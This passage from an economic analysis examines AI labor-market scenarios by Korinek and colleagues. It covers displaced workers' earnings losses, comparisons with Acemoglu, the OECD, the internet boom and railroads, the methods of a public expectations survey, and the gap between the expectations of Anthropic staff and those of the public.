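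Elastic demand is much more plausible for one occupation than for all cognitive work. Cheaper software can take customers' money from other products, and software companies can hire from other industries. But cognitive occupations already employ most workers, so the whole group could grow only by drawing people from construction, transport, food and care, when the economy needs more of all of these. Even in software the evidence is mixed, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in their use. Some exposed occupations will probably grow, so the model overstates how many people have to leave cognitive work. But if AI automates most of what people use it for, it is still more reasonable to assume that total cognitive employment will fall.

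### What displaced workers lose

The model does not track individual workers. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, so an engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first month. In the extreme scenario, she would earn about 50 percent more than the engineers who kept their jobs.

Studies of actual job loss find instead that displaced workers can suffer large, lasting losses in earnings. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers from 1974 to 1986 to compare 9,568 people who left an employer after at least six years with 14,028 who stayed. Those who left firms in distress lost an average of 25 percent of their annual earnings in the long term. Their pay began to fall before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms lost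 a lot.

The western half of the state had double-digit unemployment in those years, so 25 percent may be too high for a healthy economy, though not necessarily for the extreme scenario. The study also leaves out anyone who earned nothing for a full calendar year, including some of the worst cases.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to track how employers' demands for computer and software skills rose in each occupation. In the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, they explain that earnings fell most for workers who lost jobs in the fastest-changing occupations, and that this was due to those who then left these occupations. People who lack the new skills move to lower-paid jobs where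 their old skills are still useful. In the extreme scenario, millions of people have to make this kind of move, but in the model their pay rises.

A Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 people found a smaller effect. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and that their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over ten years than those of people who never lost a job. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more readily. But Jacobson and colleagues found that losses in Pennsylvania depended only slightly on age, so being young may protect workers less when the local economy is weak.

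Losses are smaller still when researchers include people who keep their jobs in a shrinking occupation. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, a study of Swedish workers, estimates these losses at 2 to 5 percent of average cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, with considerably larger losses for the lowest paid. Slow decline gives people time to retrain or retire, so the Swedish study is a better comparison for the modest and substantial scenarios than mass layoffs in Pennsylvania.

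Including such losses would barely change the GDP figures. If the 1.8 percent of workers who cross over in the substantial scenario each produced a quarter less than the model assumes, GDP would be about a quarter of a percentage point lower. But those workers would lose a quarter of their pay, perhaps for decades, and neither the average wage nor the unemployment rate would show it.

### People who stop looking for work

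In the model, everyone in the labor force is either working or looking for a job, and nobody gives up or retires early because of AI. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) shows that some displaced workers do leave the labor force. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

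Nearly half of the people without a job were therefore not looking for one. If the additional unemployed people in the extreme scenario stopped looking at the same rate, the overall unemployment rate in 2030 would be about 8.5 percent instead of 11.9 percent, even though just as many people would be out of work. Some of the people who left the labor force would have retired anyway, so the true effect is probably smaller.

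Retirement and new careers can also make the transition easier than the model suggests. A 62-year-old manager who retires and is not replaced leaves cognitive work without having to look for another job, and a student can train as an electrician from the start. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much of the movement between occupations has historically happened through people entering and leaving the labor force. In their model, new workers instead join the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to their current sizes. This assumption probably overstates unemployment in the substantial scenario, where only 2.5 percent of workers have to move over several years.

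It would help much less in the extreme scenario, where about 13 percent of the labor force leaves cognitive jobs in three and a half years. Many of these workers would be too young to retire but old enough that starting again would be hard. In the government survey, 72.9 percent of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found new work, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

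## The modest scenario and the idea of AI as a normal technology

In the modest scenario, AI performs only 4 percent of the economy's task instances at the start of 2030, so few people have to leave cognitive work and the labor market hardly changes. Korinek and colleagues report these results:

| Start of 2030 | No-AI path | Modest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 |
| GDP growth over the previous twelve months, % | 2.0 | 2.4 |
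| Average wage, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wage in other occupations, % above no-AI path | 0 | 1.1 |
| Labor share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| Total labor income, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total capital income, % above no-AI path | 0 | 3.1 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, % | 3.8 | 3.9 |

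The government's monthly unemployment rate has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise of 0.1 points would be too small to detect. Even in this scenario, which disrupts the economy least, owners of capital receive roughly three quarters of the gains. Labor income starts at 60 percent of GDP and rises by 0.6 percent, which adds about 0.4 percent to GDP. Capital income starts at 40 percent of GDP and rises by 3.1 percent, which adds about 1.2 percent.

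The GDP gain equals about ten months of ordinary growth, so in January 2030 the economy is as large as it would otherwise have been around October of that year. With the mid-2026 inputs, the paper's first-order formulas already put GDP 0.6 percent above the no-AI path, so AI adds only about 1 percent more over the following three and a half years.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

Korinek and colleagues write that AI acts like a "normal technology" in this scenario. They put the phrase in quotation marks but cite nobody for it. It became popular through *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there.

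In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people and organizations stay in control of it. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They call this future the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the word to reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that will soon escape human direction.

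Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will be slow because several steps separate a capable model from a changed economy. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, distinguishes four. In contract review, for example, a laboratory first trains a model that can read contracts, and a software company then turns it into a product that a law firm can rely on. Next, the firm's lawyers have to learn when to trust it. Finally, the firm may have to change how it bills clients and who answers for mistakes, and some of those changes may depend on regulators. A better model speeds up the first step but does little for the last. Their example of how long the last step can take is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

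Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI's effects will be gradual even if the technology keeps improving rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. In a May 2026 newsletter post with three colleagues, they accepted that evidence is mounting that AI agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. This is compatible with their thesis because the evidence concerns what AI can do, while the thesis is about its effects. Benchmark results can therefore hardly refute the thesis, which has to be tested on how much organizations use AI and how they change around it.

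They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve its own successors with little human help. They still doubt that this would produce superintelligence, because many obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, so a better design would not remove them.

### Small effects, slow spread and human control

A review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell praised the label "normal technology" as a catchphrase and predicted it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The scenarios paper is a fair example of this. The label can mean that AI has a small economic effect, that it spreads slowly, or that people can control it, and each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others.

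In the modest scenario, AI has a small economic effect, and Korinek and colleagues call it "a small technology." Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, would not describe it that way. They compare AI to electricity and place their expectations for its effect on labor at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor said 2027 would look pretty much like 2025, which is consistent with a gain of 1.6 percent by 2030. But a small effect by 2030 could be followed by a very large one by 2050, and the scenario ends too early to distinguish a minor technology from a major one that takes decades to have its effect.

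The modest scenario also assumes that AI spreads slowly, with the diffusion share rising from 10 to 20 percent. The model assumes this rise without representing any mechanism behind it, such as products, training, liability or regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why someone might choose so low a figure. Adoption still grows in the scenario, and AI's share of all task instances almost triples in three and a half years.

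The scenario does not address control of AI, because the model leaves out catastrophic risks. Korinek and colleagues note that these risks could be important in any of the three scenarios.

The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published. They say Thompson accepts their thesis that AI will affect jobs slowly, because growth has been average and unemployment low, but rejects their optimism about safety. They agree that the two arguments are separate. Their argument about jobs depends on how long organizations take to adopt AI, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Attackers do not have to wait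 for organizations to adopt AI, so it could help someone shut down a hospital's computers even if it added only 1.6 percent to GDP.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, mainly disputes its claim that AI is a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. A reader could accept this objection in full and still expect GDP to follow the modest scenario.

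Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Licensing which AI models a company may release could do all three. They prefer what they call resilience, which means strengthening defenses wherever an attack may come from, for example by paying experts to find security flaws in schools and power grids or by screening orders for synthetic biology materials. They do not oppose every restriction, and they consider export controls on chips modest. They expect a rough transition in which hospitals and small government agencies will be at real risk.

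The scenarios paper does not support this program. Korinek and colleagues write that institutions would need only small adjustments if AI's economic effects were modest, but they are discussing how people earn a living. Their model leaves out AI safety, so a government could not rely on the remark as advice on that subject.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Korinek and colleagues say their 1.6 percent figure is slightly above the estimate in Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) and close to the OECD's estimates.

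Acemoglu uses the Eloundou ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, and finds that about 19.9 percent of the economy's work is exposed to AI. A study of computer vision had estimated that firms would find it profitable to hand 23 percent of exposed work to AI within ten years. He applies that share and gets 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks.

For the saving on each task, he averages two experiments. AI cut the time for professional writing by 40 percent, and an early version of the customer-support study showed a 14 percent gain, so the average is 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of the work, which reduces the saving in total costs to 14.4 percent. Hulten's theorem then gives the gain in total factor productivity:

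0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

Acemoglu regards his estimate of a 0.66 percent productivity gain (0.71 percent in an early draft) as an upper limit, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent. GDP rises by more, about 0.9 to 1.6 percent depending on the assumptions, because higher productivity leads to more investment.

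His inputs are almost the same as the modest scenario's. He has AI doing 4.6 percent of tasks, compared with 4 percent in the scenario. His 27 percent saving in labor cost is 0.31 in logs, compared with 0.30. The productivity gains are also nearly identical, at 0.66 percent and 0.7 percent.

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain in six years, counting from 2024, and the gain is still accelerating when the paper's projections end. If the scenario's curves for the affected share and diffusion continued to the start of 2034, AI would perform about 11 percent of task instances. By the first-order formulas, GDP would then be roughly 4.5 percent above the no-AI path, about three times Acemoglu's highest estimate for the same decade. Someone who agrees with Acemoglu would therefore expect a gain clearly below 1.6 percent by 2030.

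There are good reasons to think his estimate is too low. The 23 percent comes from image-recognition systems, which a firm often has to build and train for one purpose. A language model can do many different jobs with little adaptation, so many more uses should be worth the cost. The two experiments also tested models from 2022, earlier, or shortly after. His caution about hard tasks has held up better. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work found that AI in late 2026 still fell short of an employee's standard on tasks without a clear measure of success.

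### The OECD's estimates

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief used a similar method in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD paper, and got much larger estimates. They combined gains measured on single tasks with ratings of exposure to AI and assumptions about adoption. They then accounted for links between industries, since cheaper legal services, for example, also lower costs for the manufacturers that buy them. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker.

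The OECD economists' estimates differ from Acemoglu's mostly because of their inputs. The OECD economists count more work as exposed, and their higher estimates assume that AI gains new abilities and that more firms adopt it. A 2025 follow-up, written with Katharina Laengle, covers the G7 countries and raises the upper estimate to 1.3 percentage points a year for economies with large finance and other knowledge-intensive service sectors, such as the United States.

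An extra 0.4 to 0.9 points of growth a year would raise output per worker by about 4 to 9 percent over a decade. Extended to 2034, the modest scenario's gain is 4.5 percent, near the bottom of that range. Its extra growth in the last year before 2030 is 0.4 points, the same as the bottom of the OECD's annual range. The modest scenario is therefore better described as the low end of the OECD's estimates than as a slightly more generous version of Acemoglu's. At 1.3 points a year, the gain over six years would be about 8 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The OECD's work therefore supports the modest scenario only for readers who prefer the OECD's more cautious assumptions.

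### The comparison with the internet

In the online explorer, Anthropic describes AI's impact in the modest scenario as roughly like the internet's and hard to see in macroeconomic data. Economists can check both claims with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour among its sources, such as additional equipment and greater efficiency in particular industries.

David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did this for information technology in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). Their figures cover US business outside farming and include firms' use of the technology as well as efficiency gains in producing it.

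| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Contribution of information technology, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 1.50 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.64 |

Information technology contributed 0.73 percentage points a year more to growth in nonfarm business after 1995 than before. Nonfarm business produces about three quarters of GDP, so this added roughly half a point a year to growth in the whole economy, or about 5 percent of GDP over nine years. The modest scenario adds an average of less than 0.3 points a year between 2024 and 2030, and approaches half a point only at the end. By 2030 its total is about a third of what the information technology boom added, though it would come close to the boom's total if the scenario were extended to 2034.

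Cheaper chips, personal computers and business software also contributed to that boom, and growth accounts do not separate the internet's contribution from theirs. Anthropic's comparison is about right for 2030 if the internet accounted for a third of the additional growth, but if it accounted for most of it, the modest scenario is too small for the comparison to hold until several years later.

The internet is a poor example of a technology whose economic effect is hard to see. Growth in output per hour doubled as the internet spread, and economists noticed, although they disagreed about the cause. The modest scenario's gain is small enough that it could be mistaken for a slight error in the baseline.

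The history of information technology is also little help in predicting what comes next. The economist Paul Krugman points out that its economic benefits came late and the boom then faded disappointingly early. Forecasts that extended the current trend would have missed the boom if made in 1990 and its end if made in 2000.

### Whether the modest scenario is too low

Some of the economists who reviewed the draft thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show, and figures on use lend this view some support. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that use is still low, citing an estimate that workers used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. However, the estimate dates from 2024, and its upper end is already close to the 4 percent of task instances that the modest scenario reaches in 2030. Hours in which someone uses AI are not the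 same as task instances that AI performs, and if the lower end is right, use could still grow a lot within the modest scenario. But if the upper end is right, use would have to almost stop growing for the scenario to come true.

Defenders answer that access to AI is easily mistaken for use. A company can offer a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI in some way, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

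The ChatGPT example also shows that such a barrier can disappear suddenly. OpenAI later made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, and nobody had to reorganize a workplace for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call that change a big deal for everyday users. The barriers in medicine are likely to last longer, because doctors are liable for wrong diagnoses and regulators oversee medical devices.

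A stronger argument for small gains is that AI may speed up work that was not the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software already made many office tasks quick, and that those still slow are often held up by regulation or other outside constraints. In law, the gains can also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit draft documents twice as fast, each may file twice as many, and the case ends no sooner. These effects would reduce the gain from each task instance even if AI use grew quickly. The finding that coding tools multiplied lines of code far more than finished releases is consistent with this argument.

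Economic history also gives a reason to doubt the extreme scenario. An article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, IMF (2025), notes that railroads, steam power and computers all raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, and warns against extreme predictions. The same history is a weaker reason to expect the modest scenario, because railroads and computers eventually changed the economy a great deal.

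AI could keep improving in the modest scenario, because low use alone can hold its share of the work at 4 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects something similar, though he gives no number. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), he predicts that the technology will get "really, really good" but enter the economy more slowly than people think.

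## The substantial scenario and what US adults expect

In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's task instances at the start of 2030, three times as much as in the modest one. That is enough to show clearly in national statistics. Korinek and colleagues report these results:

| Start of 2030 | No-AI path | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above no-AI path | 0 | 8.3 |
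| GDP growth over the previous twelve months, % | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Average wage, % above no-AI path | 0 | 2.1 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, % from no-AI path | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wage in other occupations, % above no-AI path | 0 | 5.9 |
| Labor share, % of income | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| Total labor income, % above no-AI path | 0 | 1.4 |
| Total capital income, % above no-AI path | 0 | 18.9 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −3.9 |
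| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, % | 3.8 | 4.6 |

Owners of capital receive about nine tenths of the GDP gain, compared with three quarters in the modest scenario. AI raises capital income by about 7.6 percent of no-AI GDP and pay in the other occupations by about 2.5 percent of that GDP, but lowers total pay in the cognitive occupations by about 1.7 percent of it. Restoring cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level would therefore take about a fifth of the GDP gain.

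In the substantial scenario, the wage in cognitive occupations rises by more than 5 percent after inflation between mid-2026 and 2030. Anthropic writes in the online explorer that knowledge workers' wages don't rise in this scenario, but that is true only in comparison with the no-AI path, on which real wages grow 1.67 percent a year.

In this scenario, AI can do half of knowledge work. It performs two fifths of that half, or 19 percent of all cognitive work, and does 14 percent without a worker.

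### Growth at "twice its normal rate"

Anthropic also writes in the explorer that the economy grows at twice its normal rate, which would be 4 percent a year. The paper's figure is 5.4 percent, or 2.7 times the normal rate. Both are correct because the 4 percent is an average over several years and the 5.4 percent covers only the last one. In the chart that Brown published, GDP rises from about $30.98 trillion in January 2026 to $36.34 trillion in January 2030, an average of 4 percent a year (ln(36.34/30.98)/4 = 0.040).

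Growth speeds up throughout the period. The paper's first-order formulas give growth of about 3.3 percent in 2027 and 4.3 percent in 2028, before it reaches 5.4 percent in 2029. Someone who expects a steady 4 percent would see two years of disappointing figures even if the economy follows the substantial scenario exactly.

### Comparisons with 1999, the labor share and the railroad

Korinek and colleagues compare the scenario's 5.4 percent GDP growth with the 4.7 percent of 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. The scenario is more unusual than this comparison suggests, because the US labor force grew by more than 1 percent a year in the late 1990s but grows by a third of a percent in the model. Output per worker therefore rises by about 5 percent in the scenario's last year, compared with roughly 3.5 percent in 1999.

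The US economy has grown faster than 5.4 percent before, including in 1984 and 2021. In both years it was recovering from a recession, so firms could rehire workers and restart idle equipment. Growth this fast would be much rarer without a preceding recession.

In the scenario, the labor share falls by four points between mid-2026 and 2030, or about a point a year. Korinek and colleagues describe this as slightly less than its entire decline over the four decades after 1980, which works out to about a tenth of a point a year. Their source is a 2014 study, which cannot cover four decades after 1980, and the size of the historical decline depends on how economists measure it. Neither problem matters much, because the difference in speed is so large.

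The explorer's claim that AI has a bigger impact than the internet or the railroad is harder to judge. The internet comparison is reasonable, since the whole information technology boom of 1995–2004 added only about 5 percent to GDP. The railroad comparison is right by Robert Fogel's 1964 estimate that US output in 1890 would have been no more than about 5 percent lower without railroads, because boats and wagons could have carried much of the freight. It is wrong by the more recent estimate of Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, who found gains several times as large, because railroads also let manufacturing grow in places where it had been held back. The railroad also had about 60 years to produce its effect, compared with six for AI in this scenario.

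### The forecasts from 2023 and 2025

The substantial scenario is supposed to match forecasts made in 2023. The closest of these is by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who expected generative AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. Six years at that rate would raise output by 9.4 percent, close to the scenario's 8.3 percent.

The match does not last beyond 2030, because the Goldman forecast is for a steady gain, while the scenario's acceleration has only begun by then. Goldman's 1.5 points a year would add 16 percent over ten years. If the scenario's curves continued to the start of 2034, AI would perform about 40 percent of task instances, and GDP would be almost 40 percent above the no-AI path by the paper's Proposition 1.

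The other forecasts on the paper's list fit less well. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI alone would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, and reached larger figures only by including other kinds of automation. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, which is less than the modest scenario's gain by 2030.

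The 2023 forecasts came within months of ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could do long tasks unaided, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Goldman's economists had changed their forecast little by August 2025, when they expected a productivity gain of about 15 percent once firms had fully adopted AI. Two other forecasters on the list, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, now take much larger changes seriously. They wrote about AI and productivity with Martin Baily in 2023, and both helped organize the economists' statement of July 2026.

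### How the survey turned answers into an economy

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult ask 10,980 US adults which scenario they expect. The online survey ran from August 11 to 23, 2026. A random half were asked about 2027 and the other half about 2030, and only the answers about 2030 went into the model.

The first question was when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. Respondents ranked the tasks, from easiest to hardest, as writing routine emails, keeping a small firm's books, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, building and maintaining a software product, producing a publishable scientific study, running a small online business without employees, and making a Nobel-level discovery. Four more questions covered use, automation, time saved and finding a new job.

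Suppose a respondent gives these answers:

- **Capability:** AI will be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030. The economists treat all eight tasks as 95 percent of cognitive work, so m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44.
- **Use:** People will use AI for 25 to 49 percent of the tasks it can do. The middle of that range gives d = 0.37.
- **Automation:** AI will write emails alone (which counts as 1), do most of the bookkeeping and tax returns with workers checking (½ each), and help workers with contracts (0). Workers will build software alone, so that task drops out. The result is ψ = 2/4 = 0.50.
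- **Time saved:** A suitable task takes half as long with AI, so a = ln 2 = 0.69.
- **New job:** A displaced worker needs 7 to 12 months to find work in a new occupation. The normal search takes three months, so μ = 0.17 × 3/9.5 = 0.05.

With these inputs, Proposition 1 puts GDP about 13 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage almost 7 percent above it, before unemployment. If the respondent had said that AI takes "a little less time", a would be 0.22, GDP would be under 8 percent higher and the average wage would hardly change. The choice of answer matters because about 49 percent of respondents think AI at least halves the time, while the rest expect a smaller saving or none. The median gain of 0.44 is therefore an interpolation between two answers.

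### What the answers imply

The table gives the median for each input and the range covering the middle half of respondents.

| Input | Median | Middle half | Modest / substantial / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.50 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.90 |
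| Gain per instance (a) | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.04 |

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, growth of 5.3 percent in the final year and unemployment of 4.6 percent, all very close to the substantial scenario. A repeat survey of 7,613 adults in September implied growth of 5.6 percent, according to Park's (2026) *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's later report on the survey.

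The model calculated these GDP figures from respondents' answers to questions about tasks, time and job searches. No respondent forecast the figures directly, so someone who expects very capable AI and a stagnant economy would still count as expecting growth.

The explorer gives the typical respondent's results as 10 percent higher GDP and about 5 percent unemployment. These figures may just be rounded, or the GDP figure may come from putting the five median answers into the model together, which gives a gain of about 10 percent after allowing for unemployment. That is more than the median of the individual results, because few people give the median answer to every question.

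The similarity to the substantial scenario is partly a coincidence. The median respondent expects AI to be able to do much more work than the scenario assumes but to do less of it without a person, and the two differences roughly offset each other. The economists also did not ask about new tasks, posting speed, wage rigidity or capital supply. They used the substantial scenario's values for all four, which accounts for part of the similarity.

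Most Americans don't agree on this future either. The answers from the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent. Anthropic counts around 10 percent of respondents as having views in line with the extreme scenario.

Park notes that people sign up for the panel themselves, so it excludes adults who don't use the internet. The economists weighted the sample to match the adult population on age, income and other traits, but weighting cannot correct for an interest in technology. Park also notes that 12 to 21 percent answered "not sure", depending on the question. Dropping these respondents removes people who may have no definite expectation.

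### Eight tasks standing for all cognitive work

Converting the task list into the affected share is the weakest step. Each task counts for about 12 percent of cognitive work, so a Nobel-level discovery gets the same weight as routine email, even though almost nobody makes such discoveries for a living and millions of people write emails at work. A respondent who changes only the Nobel answer from "never" to "by 2030" adds 0.07 to m, more than the whole rise that the modest scenario assumes between mid-2026 and 2030. In the survey, 39 percent expected such a discovery by 2030 and 40 percent said it would never happen.

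The list also leaves out much of what cognitive workers do, such as teaching a class, managing staff or calming an angry customer. Respondents seem to take such work into account when they think about their own jobs. The median answer on the task list translates into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when the survey asked employed people what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that AI will be able to do about as well as they can by 2030, the median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent.

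Using 27 percent would lower m from 0.44 to 0.17, below the modest scenario's value. With the other median answers unchanged, Proposition 1 then gives a GDP gain of about 4 percent instead of about 11 percent. Korinek and colleagues say this gap is common in surveys about new technology, and people may well underestimate how replaceable their own work is. But they know their own work much better than contract negotiation or laboratory science. The true expectation probably lies between the two figures, which would put the public between the modest and substantial scenarios.

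A more direct question, in a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also gave a lower figure. The public expected generative AI to assist 10 percent of US work hours by 2030, whereas the median answers for capability and use in the Morning Consult survey multiply to 18 percent of all task instances (0.44 × 0.40).

The question about time saved introduces errors in both directions. It is about today's AI, but the economists use the answer for 2030, so their estimate is too low by whatever improvement people expect. It is also about a task that AI is well suited for, and the model applies the same saving to everything AI does, which makes the estimate too high.

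The coding works especially badly for the roughly 30 percent of respondents who said AI saves no time even on a suitable task. If such a person gives the median answer to everything else, Proposition 1 puts GDP 5 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage 3 percent below it, because the model still moves work from people to capital. In reality, firms would have no reason to automate if it saved nothing, and under the paper's Equation 7 they would do better to give the tasks back to workers. The GDP gains implied by these respondents' answers are therefore too high, and correcting them would probably lower the bottom of the range more than the median.

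### What people say about jobs

In other polls, Americans expect a worse outcome for jobs than the one in the substantial scenario. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. People who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 points, but those who expected it to create more jobs were outnumbered by about 30 points. Stanford HAI reports that 64 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and only 5 percent expect more. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state.

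In the substantial scenario, the economy has less than 1 percent fewer jobs than it would without AI. Many of the people whose answers imply this scenario may expect a worse outcome. According to DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, US adults in Anthropic's survey expected unemployment of about 8 percent in 2030. The brief may be unreliable, but if the figure is right, people expect far more unemployment than the 4.6 percent the model calculates from their other answers.

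Nolan reports that respondents were also worried about younger and entry-level workers. The model cannot be used to test whether that worry is justified, because it does not distinguish workers by age or experience.

### The gap between the public and Anthropic's staff

In October 2026, the same five economists compared the US adults' answers with those of 1,334 employees of the AI company Anthropic, who were asked mostly the same questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do today but differed sharply about 2030. Among the staff, 91 percent thought a Nobel-level discovery was likely by then, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

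Park reports that the model turns the median staff member's answers into GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public. The staff figure is higher than the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent. Sacher and colleagues present it as employees' opinion, not as the company's forecast.

Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the difference in growth. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say it cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. Cutting a task to a quarter of the time is a gain of 1.39 in logs, far above the 0.80 that the extreme scenario assumes for 2030. Much of the disagreement about growth in 2030 therefore comes from how much time people say AI already saves them.

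That experience is useful evidence about work inside an AI company but a poor basis for projecting the whole economy. Many of the staff write software, where AI has advanced furthest. Their reports of speedups may also be wrong, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Even an accurate report of a fourfold speedup on a suitable task would overstate the average speedup across everything AI does in hospitals, schools and sales departments.

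Among both staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have similar ideas about how the labor market works and disagree mainly because they have had different experiences of what AI can do.

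## The extreme scenario: very fast growth with high unemployment

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's task instances at the start of 2030 and does nine tenths of them without a worker. Growth and unemployment normally move in opposite directions, because firms need more people to produce more. Here both rise. Most of the additional output comes from AI and other capital, and cognitive jobs disappear faster than other occupations can hire. Korinek and colleagues report these results:

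| Start of 2030 | No-AI path | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, % above no-AI path | 0 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous twelve months, % | 2.0 | 15.4 |
| Average wage, % above no-AI path | 0 | 9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, % from no-AI path | 0 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other occupations, % above no-AI path | 0 | 33.6 |
| Labor share, % of income | 60.0 | 45.2 |
| Total labor income, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.5 |
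| Total capital income, % above no-AI path | 0 | 81.4 |
| Cognitive employment, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers, % | 2.9 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, % | 3.8 | 11.9 |

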